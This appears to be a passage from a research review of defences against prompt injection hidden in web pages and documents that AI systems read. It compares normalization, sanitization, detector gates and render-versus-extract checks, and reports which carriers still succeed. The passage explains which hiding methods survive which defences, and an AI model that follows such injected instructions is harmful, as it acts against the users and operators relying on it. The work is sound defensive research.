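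Normalization had little effect on look-alike letters because the replication used NFKC, a standard procedure that converts variants such as full-width letters to ordinary ones. NFKC doesn't turn a Cyrillic letter into a Latin one, because Unicode treats them as different letters. A pipeline needs a separate table of pairs for that, so two products that both advertise "Unicode normalization" may protect against quite different things. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written text, used a table of 47 pairs and also stripped invisible characters. With the thresholds unchanged, cleaning brought one detector's false-accusation rate on text with invisible characters from 98.5% back to 1.0%.

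The citation prompt didn't help in the replication, where ASR was 13.6% with it and 13.1% without. Ghadamyari and Habibi asked for citations but didn't check them, whereas Guo and Wei's system regenerated any sentence without a citation. That may explain much of the gap between 13.6% and 4.7%. The choice of carriers explains some of it too, since four of the nine in the replication survived cleaning.

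Llama 3.3 70B, a larger main model, was no safer. It followed 57.4% of the payloads without defences and 21.7% with cleaning and the citation prompt.

### When normalization makes a payload readable

In the replication, cleaning made attacks that used invisible characters succeed far more often. Without a defence, the main model followed the payload on 1 of the 109 pages with these characters. After cleaning, it followed the payload on 35. Ghadamyari and Habibi explain that the characters had garbled the instruction for the main model as well, and that normalization repaired it. By contrast, normalization had lowered ASR for invisible characters from 23.2% to 7.8% in Guo and Wei's test.

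Models differ in how well they read such text. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted invisible characters into school maths problems. With one invisible character after every visible one, DeepSeek's reasoning model still solved 88.5% of the problems, down from 94.4% without them. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 95.6% to 57.5%, and to 2.2% with three invisible characters after each visible one. Llama models performed very poorly, and within each family the smaller models did worse.

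Normalization could easily help an attacker when the main model is a small Llama and make little difference when it is a stronger reader. Barach's simulated screener is designed to read through invisible characters, so it could not have shown normalization helping an attacker.

The choice of model can't fully explain the conflict, though, because Guo and Wei also tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama. They probably inserted the characters differently. The drop in ASR they found is also puzzling, because deleting invisible characters from a payload the model can already read should leave it just as readable. The drop would make sense if the invisible characters themselves encoded the payload, because stripping them would then delete it. Other researchers can't check this without the original pages.

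### Detectors that read the markup

The injections that remain after cleaning are mostly instructions in readable text, which detectors are meant to catch. Ghadamyari and Habibi tested several detectors as a gate between the retrieval step and the main model. The best small detector was Kev, an open decision model with 4 billion parameters, which answers fixed questions about a text with a score instead of generating words. Kev scored each passage on whether it instructed an AI, and the gate dropped passages that scored above 0.5.

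Kev's AUROC was 0.94 on a page's HTML and 0.87 on plain text. Two other decision models, Tev1 (0.85 vs. 0.81) and Laya (0.75 vs. 0.63), also did better on HTML. A fourth, Von, scored 0.40 on HTML, which is worse than guessing.

The table gives ASR by carrier when the gate reads HTML. In the last column, the gate read the original page, while the main model received cleaned text and the citation prompt.

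| Carrier | No defence | Cleaning only | Gate only | Cleaning, citation prompt and gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible text | 43% | 40% | 22% | 25% |
| Code block | 25% | 26% | 10% | 9% |
| Look-alike letters | 20% | 17% | 8% | 9% |
| Invisible characters | 1% | 32% | 0% | 7% |
| Hidden text | 26% | 0% | 8% | 1% |
| Off-screen text | 32% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| SVG title | 36% | 1% | 16% | 0% |
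| Image description | 38% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
| ARIA label | 29% | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| All carriers | 27.9% | 13.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% |

The gate roughly halved ASR for visible text, which cleaning barely reduced, but did almost nothing about image descriptions and ARIA labels, which cleaning removed. The apparent rise for ARIA labels amounts to about seven pages, so it could be chance. Or the gate may have dropped harmless passages, leaving less text to compete with the payload for the main model's attention.

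Kev's weakness on image descriptions seems to conflict with the original BrowseSafe results, where detectors did better on such attributes than on paragraphs. The two tests used different payloads, pages and detectors, so the weakness may have more to do with Kev than with image descriptions.

Adding the gate to cleaning and the citation prompt cut the overall attack success rate from 13.6% to 5.7%. The gate stopped 86 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but 8 that would otherwise have failed got through. It also wrongly dropped 4 of 186 harmless pages that contained instructions for human readers, a false positive rate of 2.2%. Those pages came from only eight templates, so the 186 results are less independent than they appear.

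Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 cut ASR to 2.9%, but the gate then dropped 27.4% of the harmless instruction pages. Llama 3.3 70B, used as an LLM judge, ranked passages better, with an AUROC of 0.99. As a gate, it cut ASR to 0.4%, but it dropped 18.3% of the harmless pages and cost about ten times as much as Kev.

The overall 5.7% also depends heavily on the mix of carriers, because cleaning had already dealt with five of the nine, and those five lower the average. For visible text alone, a quarter of the attacks still succeeded with every defence switched on. Visible text was the most common delivery method in Unit 42's monitoring data, so the rate in a deployment could be well above 5.7%. However, most of the reworded payloads that Ghadamyari and Habibi tried failed even without defences, since the main model was less likely to follow them.

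### Should the detector read the raw page or the cleaned text?

A developer can clean the page first, then give the same text to both the detector and the main model. This avoids false alarms about text that the main model never receives. Liu found that stripping markup also reduces some detectors' other false alarms. But cleaning also removes the evidence that someone tried to hide something.

Alternatively, the detector can read the raw page while the main model gets the cleaned version. Barach's pipeline works this way, and Ghadamyari and Habibi recommend it. The detector can then treat the hiding as evidence, regardless of the hidden sentence's content. In Barach's test, the detector caught every reworded payload that used a hiding technique.

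Kev's higher AUROC on HTML seems to support the second arrangement, and BrowseSafe-Guard also did better on HTML than on simpler views. Ghadamyari and Habibi caution that part of the advantage may come from the HTML input covering more of the page. It could include up to 8,000 characters, while the plain-text input was a single chunk of at most 512 words.

The advantage looks even smaller in their detailed results. At a threshold of 0.35 and without cleaning, the gate on HTML cut ASR to 10.2% and dropped 31% of the passages retrieved for attacked questions. On plain text, it cut ASR to 11.4% and dropped 19%. The dropped passages included pages written to mislead, which a system may be better off without, so dropping fewer passages isn't necessarily better. Settling this would require the plain-text gate's FPR on harmless instruction pages, but the published comparison gives that rate only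 for HTML.

The "plain text" in this comparison also still contained hidden sentences, image descriptions and ARIA labels, so it wasn't cleaned text. Neither study ran the same detector on both raw and cleaned pages while keeping the main model's input the same, so choosing between the two arrangements remains largely a matter of judgement.

Raw markup makes some detectors less effective. A perplexity filter measures how predictable a text is to a language model and rejects text that is too surprising. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) covers web pages of computer-generated nonsense, which site owners serve to trap the crawlers that collect AI training data. HTML tags are so predictable that they keep a nonsense page's perplexity under the filter's limit. Removing the tags roughly doubled the median perplexity and pushed the pages over the limit. This filter screens training data, not injections,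 but an injection detector that relies on unusual wording could have the same weakness.

Running the detector on the raw page also creates false alarms. Many hidden injections on live sites are only pranks or attempts to deter scrapers, and the page is safe to use once cleaning has removed them. Ghadamyari and Habibi's gate drops these pages, which matters little when the search returns four others but would be a serious loss when the user asked about that page in particular. Having a person review the page, as Barach suggests for résumés, is practical only where someone is available to do it.

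The rule-based filter described in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) avoids choosing between original and normalized text. It checks four versions of each input, including both of those, against 93 patterns, so it can detect both an odd character and the phrase that character interrupted. As with the several page views in BrowseSafe++, each extra version adds false alarms. *WebSentinel* (2026) presents a detector that first picks out suspicious segments of the HTML and then evaluates each one. An agent could delete the flagged segment and keep the rest of the page.

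Normalizing training data can weaken a detector. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector for AI-written text, originally normalized both its training data and the text being checked. It got better results by training on raw text and normalizing only the text being checked, because cleaning the training data had removed the examples of altered text that the detector needed to learn from.

### Comparing displayed text with extracted text

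A sanitizer has to recognise each way of hiding text. A more general method is to display the document, read the text on the screen and compare it with the text extracted from the file. Words that appear only in the extracted text are hidden, whatever technique the attacker used.

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) presents a tool that looks for hidden injections in PDF and HTML documents. The tool first finds passages that resemble a short list of common injection phrases. It then renders the part of the page containing each passage as an image, runs text recognition on the image, and flags the passage if the suspicious words are missing. Because it ignores visible passages, it doesn't flag a paper that quotes injections as examples.

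The tool found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that had one, mostly CVs and preprints, and flagged none of the six documents in which the prompt was visible. It also raised false alarms on 3 of the 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, for a false positive rate of about 0.09%. All three false alarms followed text-recognition errors.

The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because Murray found the documents by searching Google for phrases much like those on the tool's list. A hidden prompt worded differently might never reach the image check. ICML's organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, yet the tool found none in the final versions. The writers may have removed them before publication, or the tool may have missed them.

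*CrackedPDFs* tests whether a detector needs a PDF's structure as well as its text. The benchmark's 29,322 generated files include harmless near-copies of the attacked ones. Prompt Guard, which received only the extracted text, caught 25% of the attacks. A hybrid detector that also used features such as text size, colour and position caught 971 of 973 attacks and flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files, or 4%.

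Most of that gap probably has little to do with structure. The hybrid was trained on files from the same generator, and Prompt Guard wasn't. Models that used only structural features had F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.65, compared with the hybrid's 0.96. A fairer test would train a text-only detector on the same files. The researchers tried a simple one, but it got a perfect score by learning marker words that their generator had left in the payloads. The hybrid also did worse than guessing on one type of hidden message that it hadn't seen in training, ranking the attacked file above its harmless copy only 42% of the time.

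Office files are harder still, because hidden text is normal in them. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, compared the output of ten popular extraction tools with what Word, Excel and PowerPoint display. Every tool's output differed from the display in at least one place. Li found 19 places where at least one tool returned text hidden from the reader, and 12 where at least one dropped visible text, such as footers and footnotes.

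Li then counted how often such features appear in 2,229 real files, most or all of them presumably harmless.

| Feature | Share of files |
| --- | --- |
| Speaker notes in presentations | 71% |
| Footers in Word documents | 56% |
| Hidden text in Word documents | 7% |
| Spreadsheet values that display differently from how they are stored | 7% |
| Hidden sheets in spreadsheets | 6% |

Barach's advice to treat hidden text as the warning sign works for résumés, but here it would flag most presentations. The spreadsheet row also shows that text can mislead without being hidden. Excel can display amounts in thousands, so a cell containing 1,000,000 appears as $1,000. Six of the seven spreadsheet tools returned the stored number. Li's test documents contained no instructions, so they aren't prompt injections, and an injection detector would have nothing to flag even when the model and the reader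 get different facts from the same file.

Li's defence, Prism, rebuilds the visible text using the file format's rules, including those for hiding passages and displaying numbers. It needs no list of suspicious phrases. It recovered the visible text of all 28 new test documents, and three current models that the ordinary extraction had misled all answered correctly. Used as a checker on 193 harmless files, it flagged 5 (2.6%), some of which did have text outside the visible area.

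The rules don't determine where a floating text box appears on a page or in what order someone reads the boxes on a slide. For these cases, Prism displays the file in two programs, has a vision model read both versions, and reports any difference instead of choosing between them. In a test with 26 slide layouts, the two programs gave different results for one. Canonicalization assumes there is one correct version to convert to, but for some documents the correct version depends on the reader's software.

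### The costs of cleaning

The simplest methods take very little time, while those that display the document are much slower.

| Method | Typical time |
| --- | --- |
| Normalization (Guo and Wei) | 5 ms per question |
| Sanitization (Guo and Wei) | 31 ms per question |
| Kev gate (Ghadamyari and Habibi) | 76 ms per passage |
| Llama 3.3 70B as a judge (Ghadamyari and Habibi) | 1.1 seconds per passage |
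| Prism, using only format rules (Li) | 0.5 ms per document |
| Prism, displaying the document (Li) | 12 seconds per document |
| PhantomLint (Murray) | 44 to 68 seconds per document |

Guo and Wei's system took about a second to answer a question without defences, so sanitization added about 3% to the response time. Kev would add 0.38 seconds if it processed five passages one after another. Almost all presentations need Prism's slow method because their text is in separate boxes. A delay of twelve seconds, or a minute, may be acceptable for a job application but not for each page that a browser agent opens.

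Cleaning also removes useful information. Image descriptions and ARIA labels help people who can't see a page use it, and agents use them for similar reasons. A button that shows only a magnifying glass may have no name apart from its ARIA label. The question-answering tests hardly measure this loss because their answers are mostly in the body text. The share of answers that addressed the question fell only from 87.3% to 85.6% in Ghadamyari and Habibi's test, and Guo and Wei report a drop of about two points on a similar measure. An agent that fills in forms could lose much more.

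Normalization can change what a text means. NFKC turns "10²" into "102", and converting look-alikes to Latin letters would corrupt a page written in Russian. Removing invisible characters can also lose information. In languages without spaces between words, such as Thai and Khmer, a zero-width space marks where a line may break, according to *Institutional Books* (2026), a project that cleans the text of scanned books. The project applies its strongest normalization only to temporary copies that it uses to find duplicate passages and never shows to readers. A detector could likewise read a normalized copy while the main model reads the original. That would avoid repairing garbled payloads for the main model, but neither Guo and Wei nor Ghadamyari and Habibi tested it.

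Code is the hardest material to clean. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) compares tools that extract text from web pages. In its examples, one tool deleted code blocks and another collapsed the spaces inside them, which can break a Python program because Python relies on indentation. A coding agent needs the code exactly as written, so a sanitizer has to leave it alone. In the replication, payloads in code blocks succeeded as often after cleaning as before. A sanitizer can remove only the comments, but Thornton's test showed that weaker models lose useful context without them.
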